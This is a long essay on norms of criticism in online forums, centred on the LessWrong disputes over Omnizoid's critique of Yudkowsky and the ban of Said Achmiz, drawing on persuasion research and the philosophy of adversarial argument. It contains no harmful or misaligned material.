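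Max H answered that the rule did not apply to the Gould case, because it matters who is under attack and in front of what audience. Gould had died in 2002, and few of Yudkowsky's readers felt any loyalty to him, so they could dispute the charges calmly. Yudkowsky had also explained the limit on genetic information in earlier writing, which readers had mostly accepted. Omnizoid, by contrast, attacked a living writer in front of people with strong opinions about him, and argued several controversial positions at once.

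The comments under the 2007 post only partly fit this description. Much of the discussion was about biology, but one commenter told Yudkowsky he was out of his depth and wildly exaggerating Gould's sins, and another asked whether an attack on one biologist belonged on the site.

Under the exception, a critic may open with the charge when the audience doesn't care about the person, but has to hold it back when the audience admires them. Admirers are the readers most likely to defer, so the rule would restrict the warning where it is most useful. Davis replied to Max H that if it matters who is under attack, the audience is at fault. Someone trying to persuade neo-Nazis would do better by never criticising Hitler, but Davis would not call that good epistemic conduct.

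Max H also passed on another commenter's advice that Omnizoid should first have written a separate article on each of the three subjects. A fourth article could then cite them as evidence about Yudkowsky if readers agreed with them, and would persuade nobody if readers disagreed. This is sensible for readers who can follow the arguments, but Omnizoid wanted to reach those who side with Yudkowsky on zombies because he is Yudkowsky. They would reject the first article and never accept the fourth. It would be more persuasive to show them errors they can confirm without settling the underlying question, such as Yudkowsky's description of Chalmers's position.

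Max H made a stronger point against Omnizoid in an earlier comment. It is hard to prove that a view is obviously wrong when a competent specialist takes it seriously, even if the view is false. Something close to this happened when a commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken about zombies but called the error quite subtle. The same commenter noted that a leading philosophy journal had published a paper defending Yudkowsky's decision theory. Yudkowsky may still have been wrong, but Omnizoid needed much more support to call him egregiously wrong.

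### What makes a rule epistemic

Davis and Max H agree that refuting first is usually wise, but they disagree about whether a rule that exists because of readers' weaknesses can be an epistemic one. Davis thinks it can't, because catering to readers' biases does nothing to help them overcome those biases. Some ideas need a whole article, and Davis considers it readers' own fault if they won't finish it.

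Max H answers that biases are ordinary facts about how minds work, and a writer who ignores them will mispredict what readers end up believing. As an extreme case, he imagines a nonsense word that would make every reader agree with the post containing it. He thinks leaving the word out would be good epistemic conduct, though he admits that it might be better to call this a rule against operating on people's brains without consent.

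Much of this dispute is about whether to call refuting first writing advice or a basic rule of reasoning. A critic who ignores writing advice has written a worse essay, but the arguments still need an answer. Breaking a basic rule of reasoning can seem to excuse people from answering, and Yudkowsky used the rule that way. One commenter warned Max H that this gives people a reason to invent rules and then disengage from critics who break them. That is a good reason to use the label sparingly, whatever the merits of the rule.

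The votes on Omnizoid's essay swung sharply after Yudkowsky's comment. Max H took this as a sign that the comment had convinced people they were wrong to upvote. A critic replied that the comment contained no new arguments, so readers had more likely rallied to Yudkowsky's side. Both explanations predict the swing, so it hardly favours either. Max H proposed an anonymous survey of the voters but left it for someone else to run.

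### The order of thinking and the order of writing

A commenter on Davis's essay distinguished the order in which critics think from the order in which they write, which the others had conflated. The commenter argued that critics should judge the ideas before the person in their own thinking. Writing in that order sets a good example and is less likely to mislead readers, but it matters less. The commenter still criticised Omnizoid for writing in the wrong order, because people who do so are more likely to have thought in the wrong order too.

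That inference is weak because many people put their conclusions first. Suppose that half of the critics who judged the ideas first open with their verdict, as do 80% of those who disliked the person first. An opening verdict then multiplies the odds that the critic began with the person by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises the probability from 50% to only 62%. Another commenter pointed out that Omnizoid's years as a fan suggest that Omnizoid started with the ideas and liked them.

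The rule about thinking has a better justification than anyone gave in the exchange. Past errors are evidence about an author only if the critic judged each claim without relying on an opinion of the author. Suppose an author is equally likely to be careful, with 10% of claims wrong, or careless, with 40% wrong. Each genuine error multiplies the odds of carelessness by 0.4/0.1, or four. If a critic can't assess three of the author's claims, but marks them all wrong out of dislike and counts them as errors, the critic's odds of carelessness rise from 1 to 1 to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%, although the critic has learned nothing about the author.

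Readers can make the same mistake. Someone who has just read that Yudkowsky is nearly always wrong may for that reason treat an unclear example as another error, then count it as evidence for the verdict. This answers Davis's question about stamps better than the reply he got. Believing that gummed stamps are superior gives nobody a reason to think that licking is fun, but believing that an author is unreliable is a real reason to doubt what the author says, and a careless reader will then count that doubt as further evidence against the author.

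Another participant argued that holding back the verdict makes an essay harder to follow, because readers don't know what it is trying to prove. Commenters can correct a clear false claim, but they can't do much about a piece that nobody finished or understood. Someone else suggested a compromise: the writer opens with "I believe this person did this" and leaves "you should believe it too" until the case is complete.

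### How readers react to attacks on a person

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured how far ad hominem attacks change people's minds in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They showed 439 American students twelve invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, each attributed to a named scientist. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence attacking the study or the scientist. The students rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the researchers compared the ratings with the average rating the same claim received on its own. They then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

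| Sentence that followed the claim | Shift against the claim, students | Shift against the claim, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
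| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The shifts in the first four rows were mostly around half a standard deviation and did not differ reliably from one another. So people who heard that the scientist was a paid consultant turned against the claim about as much as those who heard that the study was flawed. The shifts in the last two rows were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

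These readers knew only that a scientist had made the claim, so it was reasonable for them to doubt it after learning of fraud. Their indifference to sloppiness is harder to defend, since careless researchers also get things wrong. The wording may partly explain it. In the foot powder example, an ethics committee had found the fraud, whereas the sloppiness was only the opinion of many colleagues.

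If the pattern holds on forums, charges of dishonesty like those against Gould will sway people much more than charges of frequent error, Omnizoid's main complaint. But a single sentence about an invented stranger is very different from an essay about a famous writer. In two exploratory studies of comments attacking Facebook posts on subjects such as homeopathy and childhood vaccination, readers' existing attitudes determined how they judged both the comments and the claims.

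People also accept personal attacks more easily when the attacks resemble a fair question. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a 2014 review, describes two experiments in which people read short dialogues and used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. They rated personal abuse as less unreasonable when the speaker presented it as doubt about the other person's authority. A critic writing about someone's reliability can always present abuse this way.

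Barnes and colleagues always put the attack after the claim, so they could not test the effect of order. Older persuasion research did test it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1987 review covered experiments in which the audience learned how credible a speaker was either before or after hearing the message. The information made less difference when it came afterwards. This gives the rule some support, since it suggests that people are less swayed by what they hear about an argument's author once they have taken in the argument.

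First impressions can also strongly affect judgment. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1957, people read two paragraphs about a boy called Jim, one describing him as outgoing and the other as withdrawn. Of those who read the outgoing paragraph first, 78% judged Jim friendly, against 18% of those who read the paragraphs in the opposite order. The first paragraph's advantage shrank or reversed when Luchins warned people against first impressions or gave them another task between the paragraphs. The order of a critic's essay probably matters much less, because its accusation and examples support the same conclusion, whereas Luchins's paragraphs contradicted each other.

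Max H's worry about people who never reach the supporting arguments resembles the problem of corrections that come too late. In a 1994 study, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports of a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. In three experiments published in 2016, Emily Thorson found that negative information about a political candidate continued to damage people's opinions of the candidate after they accepted a correction, even when the correction was immediate.

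The lasting damage is small on average. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, covering 32 studies and 6,527 people, found that the effect remaining after correction was a correlation of 0.05, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked less well when they came after a delay, or when people had met the false information repeatedly or from a credible source. A mistaken accusation in a forum post therefore does most harm when it comes from a trusted member and nobody answers it for days. This risk and the strong reactions to alleged fraud give critics good reason to withhold charges of dishonesty until they have given the proof. They have much less reason to withhold a plain statement that someone is often wrong.

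## Who pays for criticism: the cost of replying and the authors who stop writing

The author usually has to answer a mistaken criticism. A commenter may need ten minutes to write an objection, and the author, who has already spent weeks on the post, may need an hour to show why it is wrong. That hour is part of the reply cost, which is the time and standing an author loses by answering a criticism or leaving it unanswered. Authors especially resent having to answer people who criticise a great deal and write no posts of their own.

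### Whether critics have to build something

Habryka once compared one such critic to a coach who doesn't play the sport but complains at length whenever a player does anything. Sabien has made a similar complaint in writing about people who criticise what others build but never build anything. Davis wrote his 2025 essay on critics partly to answer comparisons like these.

He argues that the good a comment does by warning readers, or the harm it does if the alleged error isn't there, depends only on its text. The comment about norms would have been just as useful from someone who never went to school, from a language model, or from a program that printed random characters and produced the same sentences by chance. So it can't matter whether the commenter also writes posts.

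Davis concedes that this holds only once readers know how good the comment is. Until then, the commenter's history helps them guess, which is why nobody would let the random-character program comment on their blog. Yudkowsky's argument about authority has the same structure. But Davis denies that a history of writing posts is the relevant kind. A coach learns the game by playing it, whereas posts and comments are both just writing, and people often start a text as one and publish it as the other.

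Habryka replied that criticism is easy to produce, often wrong, and hard to check, whereas good work is hard to produce but fairly easy for other people to verify wherever they can measure performance. A person's good posts are therefore strong evidence that a long exchange with them will be worthwhile, while many medium-quality criticisms are weak evidence.

Another commenter asked why readers couldn't judge critics by their other criticisms. Suppose half of all critics are good and are right 80% of the time, while the other half are poor and are right 20% of the time. A stranger's criticism has a 50% chance of being right. If 70% of the people who write good posts are also good critics, learning that this critic writes good posts raises the chance to 62%. Learning instead that four of the critic's five earlier objections were right raises it from 50% to 79%. Past criticism is the better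 guide if somebody has checked it, but Habryka objects that outside mathematics and similar fields, checking it is most of the work.

The knowledge or experience a critic needs also depends on the kind of criticism. As one commenter noted, disputing a fact about Woodrow Wilson's tooth-brushing habits requires knowing about Wilson, while someone who has struggled with length in their own posts can better judge whether a post is too long.

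In 2018 a LessWrong user told Achmiz that he would be more credible if he wrote posts. Achmiz answered that few ideas were good enough to justify adding to the flood of words, and that he wished more people thought so. He also quoted the poet Paul Valéry, by way of Daniel Dennett, as saying that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and another to choose among them. Achmiz thought the community had plenty of people making up combinations and had neglected the choosing.

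A critic who offers no alternative can still be useful. Readers gain from learning that a proposed bridge would collapse, even if nobody has a better design yet. If critics had to propose solutions, problems that nobody knows how to solve would go unreported.

### The value of a critical comment

The disagreement is easier to follow if we write out what a critical comment is worth to a forum:

value = pB − (1 − p)M − R

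p is the chance that the criticism is right; B is what readers gain if it is right; M is the harm it does if it is wrong, for instance by leading readers to reject something true; and R is the burden of replying. Davis's essay is about the first two terms. Habryka's objection is mostly about R, and about how hard it is for readers to learn p.

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka guesses, without measurements, that an acceptable reply usually takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment. Suppose a comment takes six minutes, so the reply time R is 30 minutes. Suppose also that 100 readers each gain the equivalent of one minute from learning of a real error, and together lose 40 minutes to a wrong criticism.

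| Chance that the criticism is right | Value if the author has to reply | Value if the author can ignore it at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 | 86 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | −28 | 2 |
| 20% | −42 | −12 |

If authors have to reply, this critic does more good than harm only when right more than half the time. If authors can freely ignore the critic, that threshold drops to about 29%. The numbers are invented, so only their pattern matters.

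The result depends a good deal on the size of the audience. With 1,000 readers, the break-even point is about 31% even when authors have to reply, because the half hour a reply takes is small compared with what the readers stand to gain or lose. With 20 readers, even a critic who is always right does net harm if every comment takes half an hour of the author's time.

That last result is too unfavourable to critics, because a right criticism often needs only a short reply. One commenter thought most critics would be happy with "oops, good pickup". If answering a right criticism takes five minutes and answering a wrong one takes 30, the break-even point with 100 readers falls from 50% to 42%. A wrong criticism can also help if the answer clears up a confusion that other readers shared.

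The table's middle column assumes that the author has to reply. An author who can choose will accept the smaller loss, either the time a reply takes or the standing lost by staying silent. If the author loses nothing by staying silent, R is zero, whether a reply would take five times as long as the comment or fifty. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much an author loses by staying silent.

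### What an author loses by staying silent

Davis thinks criticism takes little from authors that they have a right to keep. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, he agrees that asking a question is usually easier than answering it, but sees no problem in that. He argues that authors who want the truth should welcome questions that expose a flaw, and that voters can downvote the stupid ones. He adds that readers reward a thorough answer more than a question, and that nobody thinks less of a famous author for having many critics.

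Habryka compares the critic's advantage to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it can't serve anybody. A hostile critic can overwhelm almost any author by asking many questions and hinting at flaws, however good the post is. The critic can drop out at any time without blame, but the author usually feels obliged to respond. Votes don't reliably help. Habryka suspects that by about the third reply, the only people still voting are moderators and a few very active users with strong opinions about the critic.

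In 2020 Achmiz wrote that authors always have an obligation to respond to simple requests for a definition or for examples, and that readers should otherwise take the author to be ignorant. Davis complains that Habryka quoted this without properly conveying Achmiz's clarification from the same day, that somebody else could supply the answer or the author could do so in later work. In 2023 Achmiz added that people should feel free to downvote and ignore comments they thought unproductive. Davis reconciles these statements by explaining that Achmiz meant authors were obliged to answer good questions. This answers part of Habryka's complaint, but Achmiz thought his own requests for definitions and examples were good questions, so authors who didn't reply to them could still expect him to think less of them.

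Readers learn something from an author's silence, and Davis points out that a norm against inferring anything from it would require them to believe something false. How much they learn depends on the author's habits of replying. Suppose authors reply 60% of the time when they have a good answer and 20% of the time when they don't. Silence then doubles the odds that the author has no good answer (0.8/0.4 = 2), so a reader who thought this 50% likely now thinks it 67% likely. A famous author might reply to only 5% of the comments they could answer and 1% of those they couldn't, and then silence moves the reader only from 50% to 51%.

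Not replying to criticism does very little harm to authors who ignore almost everybody but a lot of harm to those who usually reply, so a persistent critic hurts conscientious authors the most. Some of this harm is deserved. In the first example, two thirds of the silent authors had no answer, and readers benefit from suspecting it. The other third had a good answer but a better use for their time.

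### The ban on Said Achmiz

LessWrong's moderators officially warned Achmiz in 2018 over a habit of asking authors for a lot of explanation while offering little in return. In 2023, after a dispute between Achmiz and Sabien, they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. In July 2025 an author barred him from commenting on their posts, and one of the resulting threads ran to about 61,000 words. By Habryka's estimates, four of the arguments about Achmiz's commenting totalled about 190,000 words. LessWrong banned him for three years that August.

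Most of his comments were reasonable and good, according to Raymond Arnold, who wrote the moderators' 2023 decision. Arnold found the first one or two on a post worthwhile but objected to the long exchanges that followed on certain subjects. In the formula's terms, the first comment supplies most of B, while R grows with every round.

#### Habryka's reasons

In the typical bad thread Habryka describes, Achmiz posts a question or remark that makes the author look negligent if it goes unanswered. The author replies at length, Achmiz calls the reply insufficient, and the author tries again. When somebody asks what standard he is applying, Achmiz says he is only discussing the subject, not judging anyone. The author gives up and probably doesn't post again. Habryka says colleagues in a mathematics department would soon ask a person who kept raising easily answered questions to interrupt less,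 but a forum, where people come and go, has no such check.

He also borrows an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence is worth 10 to the offender and moderators catch one offence in five, the penalty has to exceed 50 to deter it. Habryka thinks disguised aggression is hard to catch and so needs a heavier penalty than open aggression. But if moderators can't easily tell a disguised attack from a sincere question, they will sometimes punish the question, and a heavier penalty makes that mistake worse.

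This comes from his fear that LessWrong would slide into the sneer attractor and die quietly as fewer people posted new ideas. He also took the LinkedIn attractor seriously. He traced it to private bargains in which two people agree to praise each other, while the scattered people who need accurate reputations have no say. His example is a hospital whose doctors refuse to join a trial that would show which of them are most effective.

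Davis objects that Achmiz doesn't fit the description of a sneering critic, because he was willing to state his objection and explain it at length. Habryka partly grants this, writing in the announcement that even Achmiz's worst comments were better than real sneering and that Achmiz clarified when asked.

#### The charge of misrepresentation

In a rebuttal of about 18,000 words in May 2026, Davis accused Habryka of misrepresenting Achmiz's comments, his effect on authors and his views on replying. The main example of a bad comment comes from a 2018 thread under an essay on teaching by Benjamin Hoffman. Achmiz put two of Hoffman's sentences side by side and wrote only "Hm." In one, Hoffman complained that conventional teaching is disconnected from students' ordinary lives, and in the other that it doesn't resemble the skills in time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories.

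Davis reads Achmiz's opening comment as making a relevant point, that fantasy is a poor guide to real skills. Habryka wrote that, as far as he could tell, Achmiz did little cognitive work in the rest of the thread. But Habryka had praised a 750-word comment of Achmiz's there as great, and Achmiz counts more than a dozen further comments and almost 6,000 words. In that thread, at least, the critic also put in a good deal of work. One reader of the rebuttal still sided with Hoffman about the opening comment, because two quotations and a "Hm" imply that the mistake is too obvious to need explaining.

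The charge about authors is easier to check. Habryka's announcement says that many top authors cited Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment. Earlier that summer he had named four such authors besides himself and said there were dozens more. Davis asked one of the four, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience of him. Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019, but Alexander then told Davis that he didn't remember the conversation, though he basically trusted Habryka. Another of the four, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka called that case complicated.

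Davis found public complaints from five authors, but only Sabien had clearly withheld a post because of Achmiz. Two of the five had said that they did not favour site-wide bans for this or that letting authors bar him from their own posts seemed a good solution. So Achmiz did discourage some authors, but the public evidence for "many top authors" is thin. Two of the four named authors are doubtful examples, which is a reason to discount the dozens who were not named. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors. Davis answers that if Achmiz had endangered the site, we would expect such complaints, so their absence would be evidence that he had not.

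#### Whether a smaller remedy would have worked

Authors with enough karma, the site's score for well-received writing, could already bar a user from commenting on their posts. They needed 50 points to do this on their personal blogs and 2,000 on the front page. Eight authors had barred Achmiz. Davis argues that this was enough, because it set R to zero for the authors who minded Achmiz and left his comments available to everyone else.

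Several people disagreed. One said that Davis and Achmiz discouraged authors from using the feature by calling those who did cowards. Davis replied that he supported the feature, but that people should also be free to criticise its use on their own pages. Another commenter, who wanted to protect conscientious friends from exhausting objections, had not known the feature existed, which suggests that the moderators could have advertised it more. The karma thresholds are also a problem, because new authors are the least able to judge which critics they can safely ignore.

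When Achmiz answered the ban, he proposed other remedies, including a good way to ignore a user, sections of the site with different expected levels of rigour, and explicit rules against particular kinds of comment. He also challenged the comparison with the mathematics department, which depends on his questions being easy to answer. He invited readers to look up all his requests for examples and count how many authors had readily supplied some. That count would be more informative than either side's description of the threads.

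Vaniver, a LessWrong moderator and board member of the organisation that runs the site, defended the ban by arguing that Davis and Achmiz treat some burdens of criticism as nonexistent, whereas the moderators think those burdens are real and want to weigh them. His model was the early Royal Society, which he thinks did well partly because it worked to keep its members supplying data and attending meetings. Davis had supposed that it succeeded because of experiments, and cited its motto, which tells members to take nobody's word for anything. Vaniver admitted that he was relying mainly on one historian.

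A commenter who had run the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning workshops, took a third position. They had found Achmiz's presence helpful, and had felt safer in some discussions after he spoke up. They would not have banned him, but thought the moderators were entitled to, because the arguments about him were taking up more attention than the site could spare. Achmiz says that the moderators started most of those arguments and kept them going.

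The same commenter offered an explanation in which nobody acts in bad faith. People can recognise most useful concepts but can't define them from the ground up. Achmiz would ask what a term meant, as a beginner might, and the author would give a rough description suited to a beginner. Achmiz would then test it as a strict definition, and it would fail. If he had said at the start that he doubted the concept, the author could have admitted that they couldn't define it and kept using it.

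After the ban, a user posted a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment under the announcement. He said he had already spent more than 60 hours on the announcement and that many new posts would take him another hundred. He also wrote that most readers take a lack of response as an admission of being wrong. Habryka now had the same problem as the authors he had wanted to protect, since he didn't have time to answer his critics and readers might hold that against him. Davis argued that a moderator's convenience is no reason to make a post harder to find.

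### Deterring weak claims and discouraging good authors

Expecting hard questions may also lead an author to drop a weak claim, find better evidence for it, or not post at all. Martin Lenz points out that proposing an idea risks more reputation than criticising one. This risk applies to good ideas as well as bad ones, so both may go unposted.

Suppose a forum's authors would write 60 good posts and 40 weak ones if nobody criticised them, and that criticism stops 30 of the weak posts and 12 of the good ones. The share of good posts rises from 60% to 83%, but readers lose a fifth of the good posts. Readers are better off overall if a weak post does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a good post does good.

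Sabien's essay on Socrates argues that criticism does more damage than critics think. One Socrates is valuable because he points out obvious flaws that others won't mention. But he wins arguments by only attacking, which leaves the other person to do all the explaining, and if many young Athenians copy him, people stop building. The most sensitive builders and those least attached to the community leave first. Critics then make up a larger share of the community, which makes it less rewarding for the remaining builders and drives more of them away. Sabien would prefer critics to propose a replacement for the faulty part instead of writing at length about the fault.

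A member of the Effective Altruism Forum for over seven years, with more than 2,500 karma, reposted the essay there from an anonymous account. This person had more or less stopped posting for the reasons Sabien gives. In the discussion, one commenter described beginning from a rough premise, such as that adults are smarter than children, and knowing that someone will interrupt to say that some children are smarter than some adults. Eventually, the commenter said, the author expects the interruption while typing, closes the draft and does something else.

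Another wanted authors to be able to switch comments off, so that critics would have to write privately or publish their own post. That would reduce the burden of replying, but many readers of the original post would never see the correction. A third admitted that their wish to post outweighed their fear of criticism only on emotionally charged subjects, such as scandals. If that is common, fear of criticism also shifts what people write about towards the topics that make them angriest.

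A commenter on Davis's rebuttal noticed that people use "nitpicking" for two things. If a proof has a sum starting from 0 that should start from 1, the author should want to know, even though the proof still holds. If someone says they need to fill their car with petrol, pointing out that they mean the tank helps nobody. The commenter thought Achmiz's opponents were complaining about the second kind, while his defenders took them to be complaining about the first.

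Davis accepts the distinction but suspects that authors use it to protect themselves by calling damaging objections pedantic. He would let readers decide which objections are pedantic. This is reasonable for readers who know the subject, but others can't easily tell a trivial objection from a fatal one, and they may take a long list of trivial objections as a sign that the post is bad.

#### Criticism before others build on an idea

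The harm a weak post does, w, depends on what happens to it next. If readers skip it, w is close to zero and little discouragement is worth accepting. Achmiz thinks w is large because other people build on weak ideas. LessWrong's moderators have suggested that the right time for his kind of scrutiny is the site's annual review, when members reassess older posts.

Achmiz answered with a distinction from software design. Designers do formative evaluations from the start, on paper sketches and early prototypes, so that they can still change course. They do summative evaluations on a nearly finished product, when they can fix only small faults. He thinks people should ask "immediately" whether an idea is coherent, before it enters the local culture and a dozen other posts rely on it. An author who finds out on the first day that an idea is incoherent can easily say "oops".

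Another member, who had written reviews of popular posts, supported part of this because the evidence behind some memorable posts was weaker than it had looked. One post quoted a claim that putting LEDs on a hat greatly increases productivity, but the underlying research had used a medical laser at a precise wavelength, and the benefits were smaller and inconsistent. Still, this member didn't think asking "Examples?" helped much, and wanted early critics to check the sources or supply a counterargument. Achmiz replied that a short question is only one part of a joint evaluation, and that it points to a gap in very few words.

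Early criticism does more good than late criticism, because it protects everyone who would have relied on the idea. It may also do more harm, since an undeveloped idea is easier to reject by mistake. One user suggested letting authors mark a post either as half-baked, which would require critics to put real effort into improving it, or as fully baked and open to any criticism. That would also stop authors from calling a post a sketch when someone criticised it and a finished theory when someone praised it.

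### Evidence that criticism drives people away

Most of the evidence from these forums consists of complaints. In 2023 Arnold could recall seven complaints about Achmiz from users outside the moderation team who had more than 2,000 karma. One gave Achmiz as the reason for leaving, and three or four others said he was a central example of what made them take part less. Arnold did not say how many such users had no complaint. Nobody was counting the people who stayed because of critics, though they exist. The commenter who had run the workshops used to imagine Achmiz's objections while drafting, and wanted to publish on LessWrong partly because Achmiz would check the work.

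People's explanations for why someone left can also be wrong. Habryka thought that two disputes in 2018, one of them with Achmiz, had roughly caused Hoffman to leave, but Davis points out that Hoffman published more than 20 further posts over almost two years before a long gap. The founder of a summer programme linked to the rationalist community says they quit after two years of what they called armchair criticism, then happily built another programme with people who had never heard of the movement, but admits that this story is simplified.

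Davis argues that a forum can spare the authors who leave, because people who care whether their claims are true want others to check them. Some surely do, but a person can want correction and still be unable to bear a long public argument. No one in the dispute measured whether the authors who left wrote better or worse posts than those who stayed.

Larger studies of other websites have had mixed results. In 2013, when the number of active Wikipedia editors had been falling for years, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues concluded that stricter quality control, including software that helps experienced editors reject changes, was a key reason why fewer newcomers stayed. But having an edit deleted is harsher than reading a critical comment, and the newcomer loses the work.

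In 2014 Justin Cheng, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jure Leskovec compared similar users of four large news sites whose comments had received good or bad ratings. Those with bad ratings went on to write more, but their later comments were worse and they rated other people more harshly. Users who had received no feedback were the most likely to leave. A downvote contains no argument, and people who write long essays may react differently from people commenting on the news. Still, a forum that removes its most active critics could lose some of the authors they used to answer, who may no longer get any replies.

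## Whether criticism has to be harsh

When LessWrong authors post less than they could, they often cite harsh comments as a reason. If critics could oppose a claim without any hostility, a forum could keep more of these authors without becoming less accurate. Philosophers of argument have disagreed for decades about how far opposition can be separated from hostility, while psychologists and economists have measured some of hostility's effects.

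### From disagreement to opponents

In her 1999 book *The Philosophy of Argument*, Trudy Govier asked how much opposition is inherent in arguing. Janice Moulton and Maryann Ayim had complained about the harsh rhetoric of professional philosophy, which they suspected of keeping women out. Govier reasoned roughly as follows, from the position of someone who holds a claim X.

1. I hold X.
2. I think X is correct.
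3. I think not-X is incorrect.
4. I think people who hold not-X are mistaken.
5. If I have to argue for X, I will be arguing against not-X.
6. As far as X is concerned, people who hold not-X are my opponents.

Govier thought steps 2, 3 and 4 each followed from the one before, and put question marks beside the last two. She concluded that anyone who argues has opponents, though they may be imaginary.

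She called this minimal adversariality. It follows from logic, because accepting a claim commits you to rejecting every claim that can't be true along with it. Someone who says that a drug lowers blood pressure by exactly ten points has rejected the claims that it does nothing and that it lowers it by five, whether or not anybody believes them. She called name-calling, belligerence, intolerance and the like ancillary adversariality, which isn't necessary for arguing. Most of that is harshness, but her list also includes dogmatism and failing to listen, and courteous people can do both.

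In *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason*, Rooney (2010) objects to steps 4 to 6. If Ann thinks one of Ben's beliefs is false, she disagrees with the belief, and treating Ben as an opponent is an "extra and unnecessary step". Both want the truth, so they are partners, and whoever gives up a false belief gains something. Words such as "inconsistent" already describe how their claims are related.

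In *Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries*, Hundleby attacks the earlier steps, which look safer. People hold many beliefs without noticing them, let alone evaluating them, so someone can hold X without ever thinking "X is correct". Nobody thinks about everything that X rules out. People also sometimes argue for a claim they don't hold, to see how well they can support it.

Scott Aikin answered Rooney by separating the purpose of an argument from its method, according to the entry he co-wrote for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). The purpose is cooperative, but the method requires somebody to raise objections to the claim, even if nobody believes them. Aikin also defends describing argument in terms of war, which feminist critics treat as part of the problem. War has rules, he says, so the comparison helps people explain what an arguer did wrong.

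Casey's *Adversariality and Argumentation* (2020) agrees with Hundleby that Govier's early steps fail for beliefs. They make better sense for commitments, the positions that people publicly undertake to defend, because commitments have logical consequences that their holders may not have noticed. But Casey, like Rooney, thinks that "inconsistent" describes a clash between two commitments better than "opposed" does, so Govier's conclusion doesn't follow from commitments either. Casey therefore returns to beliefs, which people can't choose as they choose commitments. For example, anyone can undertake to argue that aliens built the pyramids, but nobody can choose to believe that 5 + 4 = 11, even for a reward.

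Casey uses that difference to make a new argument for Govier's conclusion. If you can't choose your beliefs, a good argument changes your mind whether you like it or not, and Casey counts any exchange in which one person tries to compel or frustrate another as adversarial. You may still welcome such an exchange, as a chess player agrees to a game but loses pieces unwillingly. Casey says an adversarial exchange needn't be aggressive, just as American football requires tackling but forbids players to lead with the helmet in order to hurt someone.

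This definition is so broad that it counts a friend as an adversary for showing you that your train leaves earlier than you thought. Casey's remarks about the downsides of changing your mind are more useful here. It can embarrass you, strain friendships and force you to revise other beliefs, however kindly the critic writes.

Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, accepts much of the criticism. She calls the six-step model "flawed" and says she could have questioned it from step 3 or even step 2. She keeps the underlying idea, and adds that anyone trying to support a conclusion has to deal with objections to it, so every argument involves some opposition.

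None of these philosophers thinks criticism has to be hostile. Rooney and Hundleby worry that people who regard each other as opponents will start behaving like enemies. Govier replies that being an opponent is different from being an enemy, even if one leads to the other. That defends her distinction, but a moderator needs to know how often opponents do become enemies, and the philosophers have little evidence about this. Govier recalls that the tone of philosophy meetings softened during the 1990s and that more women took part, without claiming that one caused the other. In the post on In Due Course, Joseph Heath suspects that philosophy's norms attract unpleasant people instead of producing them. If he is right, a field that invites attacks on ideas will be harsher even if attacking ideas makes nobody ruder.

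### Politeness as a way to win

Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, distinguish arguers' motives from their roles. People with an adversarial attitude want to win, and will keep good reasons out of the discussion if that helps them do so. People who adopt an adversarial stance take on the role of looking for objections, and may do so for everyone's benefit, like a friend who looks for flaws in a draft.

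Someone determined to win an argument can be perfectly polite. Katharina Stevens describes arguers who insist on civility so that the other person must either drop a point or look mean for pressing it. A rule against rude words would not stop this tactic, and might even help the people who use it.

Stevens and Cohen also observe that arguers can switch roles. A critic can help an author who is struggling to put a reason into words, then go back to attacking the result. This would answer Heath's complaint that philosophers never offer a positive suggestion. Their ideal critic is the "angelic devil's advocate", who raises every objection that the argument needs and never goes too far. They say that we need such critics but can't have them, because real people get attached to winning.

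In 1999 Govier proposed politeness as the remedy for hostility in argument. Several philosophers, among them Audrey Yap, accept her distinction between opposition and hostility but reply that politeness demands different things of different people. Women are often expected not to sound too sure of themselves. If a woman complies, listeners may take her assertions for questions, and if she doesn't, they may dismiss her as rude. Burrow (2010), in *Verbal Sparring and Apologetic Points*, argues that such norms undermine women's authority whether women follow or break them. Yap and Tempest Henning add that manners vary between cultures. Govier called directness a way of showing respect, which Henning considers a Western assumption.

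Govier now accepts this, though she doubts that recommending rudeness would do women any good. So a forum's ban on "rude" comments depends on how readers hear them, and readers may hear the same sentence differently when different people say it. A ban on particular acts, such as calling someone an idiot, depends less on who is speaking.

### The case for tolerating harshness

Moderators can judge a comment's tone in seconds, but they may need hours to judge whether it is correct, so any rule about tone is easy to turn against a critic who is right. One preprint server barred Jorge Hirsch for inflammatory language, although his complaint about the superconductivity data was sound. His wording may well have been as bad as the staff thought. But while he was barred, the server's readers heard less from one of the few people who had examined the data closely.

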